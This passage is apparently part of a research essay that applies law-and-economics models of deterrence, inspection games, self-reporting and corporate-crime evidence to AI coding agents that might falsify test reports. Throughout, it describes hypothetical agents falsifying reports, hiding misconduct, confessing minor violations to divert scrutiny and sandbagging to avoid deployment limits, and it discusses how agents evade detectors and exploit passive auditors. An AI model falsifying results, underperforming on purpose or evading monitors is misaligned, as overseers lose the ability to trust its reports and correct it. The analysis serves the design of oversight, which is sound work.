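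Suppose the coding agent can't hide its misconduct, the penalty for getting caught is 30, and the inspector checks half of 1,000 reports. The penalty for confessing is 15. If the agent gains more than 15 from falsifying on 200 of the tasks, it falsifies those reports and confesses, which leaves 800 for the inspector. Checking half of these takes 400 inspections instead of 500 and deters falsification just as well. Kaplow and Shavell prove that this kind of saving is always available in their model. Competition authorities apply a similar idea when they offer leniency to cartel members who come forward.

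Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, points out another benefit of confession: offenders who confess don't waste effort on hiding. But if an agent can hide its misconduct, the developer has to set a lower penalty for confessing. An agent that loses a total of 6.7 by hiding its falsification won't confess if the penalty for confessing is 15, so that penalty has to be below 6.7.

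Sanchirico objects that offenders differ in how well they can hide. Suppose a second coding agent is worse at hiding and loses 5 for each unit of hiding effort. With a penalty of 30, it would lose at least 12.3 by falsifying, more than the 10 it would gain, so it reports honestly. If the developer now lowers the penalty to 6.5 for agents that confess, to attract the skilled agent, the clumsy one can falsify, confess and keep 3.5. The discount reveals the skilled agent's misconduct but also gives the clumsy agent a reason to falsify.

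Offenders can also confess to a minor violation to distract from a serious one. Sanchirico suggests this tactic as one explanation for why the violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting program were disproportionately minor. A coding agent might similarly admit to skipping a test so that nobody checks the logs for something worse.

### Rewarding the confession separately

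OpenAI has tried a more generous version, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first answers the user and is then asked for a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty. Admitting to a hack increases the reward for the confession and doesn't change the reward for the main answer.

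OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 22% of its violations. Most of the failures seemed to come from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed, rather than an attempt to mislead.

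A separate grader scores the confession, and the model could learn to deceive that grader too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating, it might fool the second grader half the time as well. But it can simply show how it cheated, which earns more than denial if the grader accepts that admission more than half the time.

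OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for both the main answer and the confession. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not it was correct. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting these failures in the main answer, while the confessions became more accurate. Eventually the model confessed nearly every time it hadn't complied. This is encouraging because the grader was no harder to fool about the confession than about the answer.

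A later analysis by Barak and colleagues found that, across most evaluations, training made the model more likely to say that its bad behavior had violated an objective. One exception was a test in which the model had a reason to underperform because it had read that a high score would prevent its use. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a high score. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive.

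Confession training doesn't deter misconduct. The coding agent keeps its 10 units for the false report and earns more by admitting it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. The developer can use confessions to find and repair faulty tests. But if it deducted 30 units for each confessed falsification, an agent that expected the deduction would go back to hiding, because it would lose only 6.7 units that way.

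Withdrawing models that confess has a similar drawback. Redwood Research likes the idea of rewarding models for revealing their own misalignment, but warns that if developers stop using every model that confesses, they select for equally misaligned models that don't.

The argument that honesty is easier may also stop holding once a model can reliably predict which denials the grader will accept. "Nothing went wrong" may then become the easiest report to write, and checking it can be as hard as checking the original work. Confessions also cover only what the developer thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues note.

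### Keeping some detectors out of training

A developer who trains against a detector may teach the model to evade it. According to Redwood Research, training against tools meant to make a model's reasoning visible can make those tools uninformative, even if the model isn't trying to fool them. The developer can keep other detectors out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

Dechenaux and Samuel's *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models a firm that can invest in avoiding detection. The best fine is the highest possible one when inspections are a surprise, as in Becker's model, but it may be lower when they are announced. A detector used in training resembles an announced inspection because the model has many chances to adapt to it.

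To see how much a withheld detector could help, suppose that half of the inspector's baseline chance of catching the coding agent comes from a method that its hiding can't affect:

p(a) = 0.25 + 0.25 / (1 + a)

The penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 falls from 60.5 to about 24. At least a quarter of false reports are detected however well the agent hides them, so a larger penalty always lowers the expected payoff from falsifying.

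This calculation applies to an agent that anticipates penalties. The agent has to know that such a detector exists for it to influence the agent's choice, but must not know enough to get around it. In training, a detector that never affects the reward can't discourage anything, and the developer can only use it to check whether the other penalties worked. If the developer uses its results to decide which models to keep, the detector begins to act as a penalty. This pressure should be weaker than that of weight updates, but a detector that decides every release will also gradually become less reliable.

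### Rewarding honest failure

All of these measures leave the gain from falsifying at 10 units. A developer can reduce that gain by giving the agent some reward for admitting that the tests still fail. If this admission earns 4 units instead of 0, the agent gains only 6 by falsifying. At a penalty of 30, it loses 6.7 by hiding, so it now reports honestly, which it did not do even when the penalty was doubled to 60.

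In the example with ten reports, rewarding an honest failure with 6 units reduces the gain from falsifying to 14 on each of the three valuable reports and to zero on the others. Hiding would now gain 42 units but take 80 units of effort, and the expected penalty of 15 exceeds the gain from openly falsifying any of the three valuable reports. Misconduct and hiding both disappear, consistent with Nussim and Tabbach's finding that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance.

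Ozer and Nti's coding experiment offers some support. Cheating disappeared when the agents could report a conflict between the specification and the tests, but the instructions that gave them this option also made the task clearer.

Like the earlier guarantee of 9.5 units for any honest report, this payment could reduce the agent's effort, so the developer may have to check some admissions of failure as well.

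## The incentives of those who inspect and punish

Every calculation so far assumes that the inspector checks as many reports as the developer planned, much as Becker's model takes the probability of detection as given. But inspections take time and money, and an inspector who finds only honest reports has a reason to check fewer of them. The agent may then have a reason to falsify again.

### The inspection game

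Economists model this as a game in which the inspector and the coding agent choose at the same time. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 unit and always exposes a false report, and each false report found earns the inspector 5. The agent gains 10 by falsifying a report and faces a penalty of 20 if caught.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent falsifies | Agent −10, inspector +4 | Agent +10, inspector 0 |
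| Agent is honest | Agent 0, inspector −1 | Both 0 |

If the agent is always honest, the inspector saves a unit by not checking. Once the inspector stops, the agent gains by falsifying, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone) is a mixed one, in which both sides randomize. The agent falsifies just often enough to make the inspector indifferent about checking, and the inspector checks just often enough to make the agent indifferent about falsifying:

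- Share of reports falsified = cost of an inspection / reward for a catch = 1/5 = 20%
- Share of reports inspected = gain from falsifying / penalty = 10/20 = 50%

The penalty appears only in the second formula. If the developer doubles it to 40, the inspector checks 25% of reports and the agent still falsifies 20%. The heavier penalty leaves customers worse off, because the share of all reports that are false and unchecked rises from 10% to 15%.

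Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, concluded that for crime in general, changing the penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law, not how often people break it. He called the opposite view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Police officers respond to drivers' decisions about whether to speed, whereas the weather doesn't respond to a person's decision about whether to take an umbrella.

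### Inspectors who move first

Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being unable to commit to a plan. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails when the policymaker moves first. If the penalty is 20 and the inspector commits to checking 51% of reports, the agent never falsifies. If the penalty rises to 40, checking 26% is enough, so a harsher penalty can again make up for fewer inspections, as Becker said.

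Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that, even without commitment, the result holds only when the changes in payoffs are small and the players choose among a few separate options. For instance, if the developer cut the penalty from 20 to 8, the agent would falsify every report even under constant inspection.

Commitment can also reverse the inspector's response to penalties. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models a stakeholder who relies on an auditor and can verify the auditor's work. If the stakeholder commits to a level of verification in advance, a larger loss for failed audits leads to more verification, because the threat of each check then produces a larger increase in the auditor's effort.

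But an inspector who has promised to check 51% of reports, and finds them all honest, would save money by breaking the promise. According to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), an agent will believe an announcement of random inspections without a binding commitment only if the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. In the example, the inspector is indifferent only while 20% of reports are false, so random inspection without commitment is credible only if some misconduct continues.

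Commitment also doesn't help if the inspector is rewarded for catching violations rather than preventing them. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase violations. The payoffs above suggest how this could happen. If the inspector commits to checking 49% of reports, it makes falsification worthwhile for the agent, catches 49% of the resulting false reports and earns almost 2 units per report. If it commits to checking 51%, it deters the agent but loses about half a unit per report.

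People in experiments respond to penalties more than Tsebelis's theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played 30 rounds of a game in which half could steal from each other and half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. The theory predicts that the higher penalty would reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not perfectly rational.

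The theory's other prediction, that rewarding inspectors more reduces crime, has better support. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found this effect in an experiment with 200 people. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. This research gives little support to the claim that penalties never matter, but good reason to expect inspectors to inspect less when penalties rise.

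### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two AI models that train together. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to have it checked. The solver earns r_A if it passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M if an audit finds misconduct. Misconduct also brings it an extra benefit Ω, the temptation. The auditor earns r_catch for catching misconduct, loses r_fp for auditing an honest answer, and pays r_audit for every audit. The mixed equilibrium is

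audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

honest share = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

For the coding agent, Ω is 10, and the penalty is the gap between r_A and r_M. Suppose a catch earns the auditor 9, while each audit costs 1 and each false alarm costs another 1. When the agent is honest 80% of the time, the expected payoff from an audit is then 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 0.

| Penalty gap | Catch reward | Audit rate | Honest reports | False and unaudited |
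|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 40 | 9 | 25% | 80% | 15% |
| 20 | 19 | 50% | 90% | 5% |

To get more honesty, the developer has to reward the auditor more for catching dishonesty. Raising both the penalty gap and the catch reward seems to solve the whole problem. With a penalty gap of 1,000 and a catch reward of 999, the formulas give 99.8% honesty with only 1% of reports audited.

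But the two models may never settle at this equilibrium. If the audit rate is slightly too high, training makes the solver more honest. Audits then earn the auditor less reward, so training makes it audit less, until the solver gains by misbehaving again and the cycle can repeat. A developer would most like an honest solver and no audits, but that isn't an equilibrium as long as the solver can gain anything by misbehaving when it isn't audited.

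For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. A model's behavior shifts gradually, so a controller that detects the auditor becoming passive can raise the reward for catches before the solver learns to exploit that passivity. In principle, this could keep the two models near a state that no fixed set of rewards would sustain.

### Training the two models together

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined the problem. The auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Both trained with GRPO for 80 rounds. After each round, the controller measured the results on separate problems and chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round. For example, one scheme rewarded the auditor more for catching bugs, and another penalized missed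 bugs more heavily. The controller favored schemes that had recently worked well but kept trying those whose effects were still uncertain.

The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all responses in which the solver submitted a wrong program. Agarwal and colleagues compared the controller with three baselines:

| Training method | Hallucination rate at the end |
|---|---|
| Adjusted rewards | 28.6% |
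| A fixed version of the controller's default scheme | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 for both models | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The adjusted rewards cut hallucinations by 52% relative to the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, they cut the hallucination rate by 32%, from 84% with the fixed 0-or-1 rewards to 56.8%.

Much of the improvement came from declining problems. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its answers were wrong, so it was almost always right to decline them. But the trained solver solved fewer problems overall than the model with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. On the researchers' measure of value, which gives a little credit for declining and a large penalty for undetected errors, it scored below even the untrained model on LiveCodeBench.

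Rewarding the solver for declining doesn't explain the whole result. The default scheme gave the same kind of reward, yet the solver's hallucination rate hardly changed. When a solver trained alone received a small reward for declining, it declined 97.5% of the problems.

The default scheme failed because its auditor stopped auditing. At one checkpoint about halfway through training, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the inspection game, in which the auditor had less reason to look as the solver improved. That can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's responses to new problems were still wrong at the end of training. The scheme also deducted 2 units for an invalid test and awarded only 1 for a catch, so an auditor that was bad at writing tests scored best by staying silent.

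Each training method had only one run, and the tests that come with coding problems make it unusually clear whether a solution is correct. The solver's errors also seem to come more from a lack of ability than from temptation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an auditor's rewards can determine whether a training setup works, but weak evidence about deterring an agent that could report honestly and chooses to lie.

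### Keeping inspectors at work

An auditor that reports no misconduct may have missed it, or there may have been none. To tell the difference, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending every answer the auditor flags, and a hidden random sample of the rest, to a more reliable judge. If the judge finds misconduct in an unflagged answer, the solver that gave the answer and the auditor both lose reward. The random sample also sets a minimum chance of detection. With a 5% sample and a perfect judge, a penalty above 200 deters misconduct that would gain the solver 10, even if the auditor never flags anything.

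A developer could also plant violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman showing that doing so occasionally can keep a monitor honest. If the reward for catching a false report is 9, an auditor keeps checking only if at least 20% of reports are false, so the developer would have to plant a great many. Raising the reward to 99 lowers that threshold to 2%.

An inspector's desire to learn can have a similar effect. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study an inspector who learns about the current risk only by inspecting. An inspector who considers just the immediate benefit stops once the risk appears low, and then can't see when it rises. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores the data. An inspector who values information for future decisions keeps inspecting at a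 reduced rate. Offenders know this and offend less, even though the inspector hasn't committed to keep inspecting. The advantage disappears if offenders can see the same detection data, so a developer should be careful about giving an agent access to its own audit history.

People who review the work of AI agents seem to become less thorough over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify the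 higher approval rate, but an agent that rarely misbehaves would benefit from the lower scrutiny either way.

### Too few people to check the alerts

More monitoring can create more work without increasing compliance. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that invests in detection and a firm that can redesign a harmful practice each time the regulator recognizes it. The firm may comply from the start, stop once it is caught, or keep redesigning indefinitely. AI monitoring can lead a firm that would have kept redesigning to stop once it is caught, but only if the regulator invests enough.

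A simple calculation shows why faster recognition deters a firm only past a threshold. Suppose a firm earns 10 units a week from a harmful practice and spends 40 on each redesign. If the regulator takes eight weeks to recognize a new version, each version earns 80, so the firm continues. If better monitoring cuts this to five weeks, each version still earns 50. The regulator handles 60% more cases, but the firm does as much harm as before. The firm stops only when recognition takes less than four weeks, because a new version then earns less than it costs. A fine would make this threshold easier to reach. If AI halved the firm's redesign costs, the regulator would have less than two weeks.

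The coding agent is like this firm if it can find a new way to falsify a report whenever the developer blocks the last one. The agent may find new methods with very little effort, so a developer who blocks them one at a time could stay below the threshold for a long time.

Jin and colleagues also find that when humans review what an AI monitor flags, false alarms matter as much as the detection rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are false and the reviewers can check 50 alerts, which they choose at random. A monitor that flags 90% of false reports and 5% of honest ones raises 67 alerts, and the reviewers find about 13 false reports. A more sensitive monitor that flags 95% of false reports and 15% of honest ones raises 166 alerts, and the reviewers find about 6.

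This example assumes that reviewers stay equally alert, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that they tire. A person who approves hundreds of routine actions a day is likely to approve a malicious one among them, but could read each request carefully if there were only five. Sending every action to a human can therefore be less safe than sending only some.

### Concentrating penalties

When enforcement capacity is limited, each violation makes the others less likely to be punished. Mark Kleiman, who co-evaluated HOPE, gives an example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If only one of them violates the rule, he pays $15 for certain, so he would rather comply. If both violate it, each has a 50% chance of punishment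 and expects to lose $7.50, so both prefer to violate.

The authorities can fix this without more capacity by announcing that they will punish Al if both men violate the rule. Al then complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too, and nobody is punished. In theory, ranking people this way works for any number of them, because nobody wants to be the highest-ranked violator.

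Kleiman and Beau Kilmer developed this into a general strategy in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). The authorities concentrate on one group of offenders until its violations fall, then use the freed capacity to add the next group. This can move a whole population from high to low violation with less punishment than spreading it evenly would require. In *Preventing crime waves* (2009), Bond and Hagerty likewise found that enforcement resources fixed in advance naturally lead to more than one equilibrium.

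A developer could start with one type of task, such as reports on payment software, and investigate every suspicious report before moving on to the next. This would free up investigators' time only if honest reports need less attention than false ones. They do when an automated monitor raises the alerts and people investigate them, because honest reports cause fewer alerts. But if people have to inspect every report, an honest one takes as long to check as a false one.

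Kleiman's ranking also works only if Al and Bob know about it and reason about each other. A policy that responds only to training penalties would learn to report honestly on payment software, but it might go on falsifying its other reports until the developer started checking those too. The developer would then have to keep checking some payment reports, or training could make the policy dishonest about them again.

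### Will the developer carry out the threat?

A developer might also fail to impose a penalty after an inspection finds misconduct. Suppose it learns in June that its coding agent has been falsifying reports since March. Withdrawing the agent would cost the developer $50 million in sales, while it expects to pay only $20 million for any further harm if it keeps the agent in use. Withdrawal can't undo the earlier harm, so the developer does better by keeping the agent, even if it announced in March that it would withdraw any agent caught falsifying reports.

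An agent that foresees this will give the threat less weight. If the developer carries out the penalty with probability c after a detection, the expected penalty is p · c · s. With p = 0.5 and s = 30, c has to be at least two thirds to deter a gain of 10.

Developers need no special resolve to apply a deduction during training, because software does it automatically at almost no cost. Retraining after a late discovery is often in the developer's interest too, because customers will pay more for an agent that doesn't lie to them. The threat to retrain is less credible if retraining would also make the agent slower or less capable. The threat to withdraw a profitable model is the least credible, and a long detection lag can weaken it further because more customers will depend on the model by then. If a successor is ready by that time, withdrawal costs the developer little, but it also deters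 the agent less.

The developer can make withdrawal more credible by reducing its cost in advance, for instance by keeping an older, well-tested model ready to take over. It can also raise the cost of keeping the agent in use. Suppose withdrawal would cost $50 million, and the developer has signed a contract to pay customers $60 million if it keeps using an agent after a confirmed falsification. Withdrawing the agent would then be cheaper than keeping it.

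Another option is to give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this separation for everyday oversight, because a person who benefits from an AI's output has a reason not to intervene. The economists whom Agarwal and colleagues cite found that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore the commitment that the main party lacks, but might collude with the agent.

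Strict rules also have drawbacks. A rule that requires withdrawal after any confirmed falsification would require it even for a trivial one. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting to see how much misconduct there is, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other.

A promise to punish can even discourage inspection. If every confirmed falsification forces the developer to withdraw a profitable model, the developer may prefer not to find any. Suppose the developer is the auditor in the solver and auditor game, and the prospect of withdrawal lowers the value of a catch from 9 to 4. Equilibrium honesty then falls from 80% to 60%. A developer that commits to penalties therefore also has to commit to inspections, preferably by people whose pay doesn't depend on the model's sales.

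## What corporate crime shows

Companies resemble Becker's calculating offender more closely than most burglars do. They employ people to estimate profits and risks, and they can compare a fine with the money an offense would bring in. They also act through agents, since a company can fix prices or falsify accounts only if its employees do it. A company outlives its employees' careers, so it may be penalized after the employees responsible have left. Similarly, an AI developer can discover a false report after replacing the model that wrote it.

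The comparison between companies and AI agents has limits. Managers have careers and consciences, which an AI agent may lack, and some managers will refuse to break the law however unlikely they are to be caught. A fined company also changes only if people inside it decide to change it, whereas a developer can change an agent directly by updating its weights. Evidence about companies is therefore most useful for judging penalties that an agent anticipates, and for judging developers, which are companies themselves.

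### How much fraud goes undetected

Court records list only the frauds that someone discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many stay hidden by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search the clients' books for hidden problems, as did journalists and investors betting on falling share prices.

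The researchers looked only at frauds that began before the scandal, so the new scrutiny could expose them but couldn't have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed every case. Then

chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies with exposed fraud / share of Andersen clients with exposed fraud

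For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's clients, the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

The estimates ranged from 29% for fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, took action. The best overall estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The 33% estimate implies that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

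The first assumption looks reasonable, because before the scandal Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk. The second is too generous, because the new auditors must have missed some frauds, so the true chance of detection is probably below a third. The companies also settled these cases out of court, so no court established an intent to deceive.

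There is no reason to expect the same rate for AI agents, but a developer could copy the method and improve on it. The developer could choose 1,000 of a coding agent's reports at random and rerun every test. If ordinary inspections find 20 false reports per 1,000 and rerunning the tests finds 60, ordinary inspections catch at most a third of false reports. The penalty would then have to exceed 30 to deter a gain of 10. Random selection makes the first assumption unnecessary, and rerunning tests is easier than reconstructing a company's accounts.

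An earlier paper by the same team, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), studied all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in exposing fraud, and investors, auditors and the SEC were not the main detectors. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had inside information or could earn a monetary reward. For the coding agent, the closest equivalent to a colleague is another agent working on the same software. That agent has inside information, but the developer may have to give it a reason to report what it sees.

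### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. In the most widely used estimate, *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) put the chance that US authorities would catch a price-fixing cartel at no more than 13% to 17% a year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal) applied the same method to European cases and found a chance of about 13%.

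Both studies estimated the yearly risk of a cartel ending from how long convicted cartels had lasted. If every cartel faces the same risk each year, the average lifetime is 1 divided by that risk, so an average of 6.7 years implies a yearly risk of 15%.

But cartels also fall apart without any help from the authorities. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that the famous 15% is an estimate of the chance that a cartel ends for either reason. Let k be the yearly chance that a cartel collapses and q the chance that the authorities discover a surviving one. It then continues into the next year with probability

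(1 − k)(1 − q)

If 85% of cartels survive each year, the authorities might be catching 15% a year while none collapse. Or 10% might collapse while the authorities catch only 5.6% of the rest. Convicted cartels would have the same average lifetime in both cases, so that average can't be used on its own to estimate the risk of being caught. The difference matters because over six years, a yearly risk of 15% adds up to a 62% chance of discovery, while 5.6% adds up to only 29%. Harrington and Wei admit that one of them had made the mistake of estimating the risk this way in earlier work.

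Convicted cartels may be unusual, for instance because unstable cartels disappear before anyone notices them. Allowing for this changes the result only modestly, to a 17% yearly chance that a cartel collapses, gets caught or both.

A developer could misread its own records in the same way. If the coding agent's bouts of falsification usually end after a few weeks, inspectors may be stopping them, or the agent may have moved on to easier tasks, where it had no reason to lie.

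Most studies find that convicted cartels lasted five to seven years on average, and punishment takes longer still. In cartel damages cases that Laborde surveyed across Europe, the authorities' decision came on average 8.4 years after the affected purchase, and the first court judgment on compensation came another 4.5 years later. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), the European Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association about $518 million in 2025 for colluding over the recycling of old cars from 2002 to 2017. The manufacturers still existed to pay the fine, but few AI models would still be in use after such a delay.

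### Whether the fines are large enough

Economists disagree about whether cartel fines outweigh the profits. In *Does Crime Pay?*, Connor and Lande (2019) calculate what a cartel's penalty should be by dividing the harm it causes by the chance of catching it, as Becker's theory recommends. The median cartel in their data raised prices by 23%. They assume a 25% to 30% chance of discovery and conviction, so the total penalty should be about 77% to 92% of affected sales.

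Connor and Lande compared this optimal level with the penalties faced by 75 cartels that US courts had convicted. They counted fines, private settlements and prison sentences, valuing a year in prison at $6 million. The penalties came to 9% to 21% of the optimal level, depending on whether they used median or mean price increases. Only two cartels may have faced penalties close to or above it. They conclude that penalties should be about five times as high.

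Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about fines in the European Union. In their model, each company decides every year whether to stay in the cartel. Staying for another year brings extra profit Δπ and a probability α of paying a fine F, so the company leaves if

F > Δπ / α

If a cartel brings a company an extra $10 million a year and the yearly chance of detection is 15%, a fine of about $67 million is enough to deter it. An earlier study by Combe and Monnier instead divided the profit from the cartel's whole lifetime by the yearly chance of detection, which gives $400 million for a six-year cartel. That figure is too high because it counts six years of profit but only one year of the risk of detection.

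A company that plans a six-year cartel from the start also breaks even if the penalty is $67 million. It has a 62% chance of being caught within six years, so it expects to pay about $41.5 million. Discovery would end the cartel early, so the company can expect only about 4.2 years of extra profit, which is also worth about $41.5 million.

Allain and colleagues compared this threshold with 121 fines on individual companies between 2005 and 2010. Depending on the assumptions, about 30% to 80% of the fines were high enough, compared with one in 64 in Combe and Monnier's study. Some fines were far above the threshold and others far below it.

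This defense of European fines depends heavily on the 15% detection rate. Under one set of assumptions, 44% of fines were high enough to deter at a 15% rate, but only 33% were at 10%. If the true rate is 5.6%, the company in the example would have to face a fine of about $180 million to be deterred. Where the figures were available, Allain and colleagues also used fines from before any reduction for cooperation, so some companies paid less than the fines they analyzed. But their threshold is higher than most cases require, because it assumes very patient companies that gain almost nothing by betraying the cartel.

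The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one compares total US penalties with harm and the other compares EU fines with profit. Harm is usually the larger amount, but it is less relevant to whether a company has a reason to offend. Connor and Lande's result is still hard to dismiss, since most cartels in their sample kept a profit after paying all penalties.

Total fines can't show whether penalties deter cartels, because fines can rise when authorities punish more harshly, when they catch more cartels or when companies form more of them. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report*, cartel fines worldwide rose to $3.3 billion in 2025, the highest since 2021, mainly because of a few large decisions.

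For an AI agent, the argument about timing matters more than the totals. Suppose the coding agent falsifies one report a day, gains 10 units each time and faces a 1% chance each day that an inspector discovers the scheme and ends it. A penalty of 1,000 then deters it, however long it planned to continue. But if the inspector can discover the scheme only after the agent has finished its work, the penalty has to outweigh the total gain from the false reports, and the agent has to care about a penalty that arrives so late.

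Late payment reduces penalties for companies too. Connor and Lande point out that US courts don't add interest for the years before a judgment. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 million payment made eight years late is worth only $68 million. Their first recommendation is to add this interest.

### Whether companies respond to penalties

A fine that on paper exceeds the profit from a violation deters only if managers take it into account. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed 410 chief executives of Australian nursing homes. They asked the executives how likely the authorities were to detect and punish violations, and how much each punishment would hurt. They then compared the answers with how well the homes complied with government standards.

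The model explained compliance poorly. The perceived chance of detection was somewhat related to compliance, but the perceived severity of punishment was not. One problem with this kind of study is that compliance can also influence perceptions. An executive whose home has passed every inspection may think that inspectors miss little, or that punishment is unlikely.

AI agents may respond to the severity of penalties even though the executives did not. Many of the executives presumably complied because they cared about their residents or thought that following the rules was part of the job, and people with these motives comply whether the fine is large or small. An agent that pursues only reward lacks such motives, so it could respond much more strongly to penalties.

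*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covered published and unpublished studies of legal and administrative measures against corporate crime. It found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions. Regulation that combined inspections with advice to companies looked more promising.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a shorter analysis by the same researchers, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. It sorted measures against corporate crime into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result depended on the type of study. Combinations had a significant deterrent effect on both companies and individuals.

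Schell-Busey and colleagues compare this with "responsive regulation", a strategy associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite. Regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company doesn't cooperate. Braithwaite's reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), welcomed the analysis but noted that most of its tests had limits. An average over such different laws and industries also can't show which part of a successful combination made it effective.

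Some of the reasons that combined measures work against corporate crime also apply to AI agents. An inspection makes a fine more likely, and advice can make compliance easier. Help with hard bugs would similarly reduce what the coding agent gains from lying, and an inspector could then catch more of its remaining false reports. Persuasion and gradual escalation are less promising because they rely on a manager remembering the last warning, which an agent without memory can't do.

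### When customers punish the offender

Fines are often the smaller part of what a company loses when its misconduct comes to light. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2002. They measured how far each company's market value fell as news of the misconduct came out. They then subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the fall that only corrected an inflated share price. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, which can lead customers and lenders to demand better terms.

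For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and damage to reputation for $2.71, more than 7.5 times as much. The reputation figure is whatever loss remains after subtracting the inflated value and the legal penalties, so some of it may instead reflect investors' discovery that the business was badly run.

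Some offenses do little damage to a company's reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputational damage accounted for almost none of the loss. Investors and customers avoid companies that have cheated them, but the people who breathe a factory's pollution usually don't buy its products. Price-fixing does harm customers, yet Connor and Lande cite a study in which share prices fell by less than 1% on news of the fines. Customers may have had few other suppliers to choose from if the main ones all belonged to the cartel.

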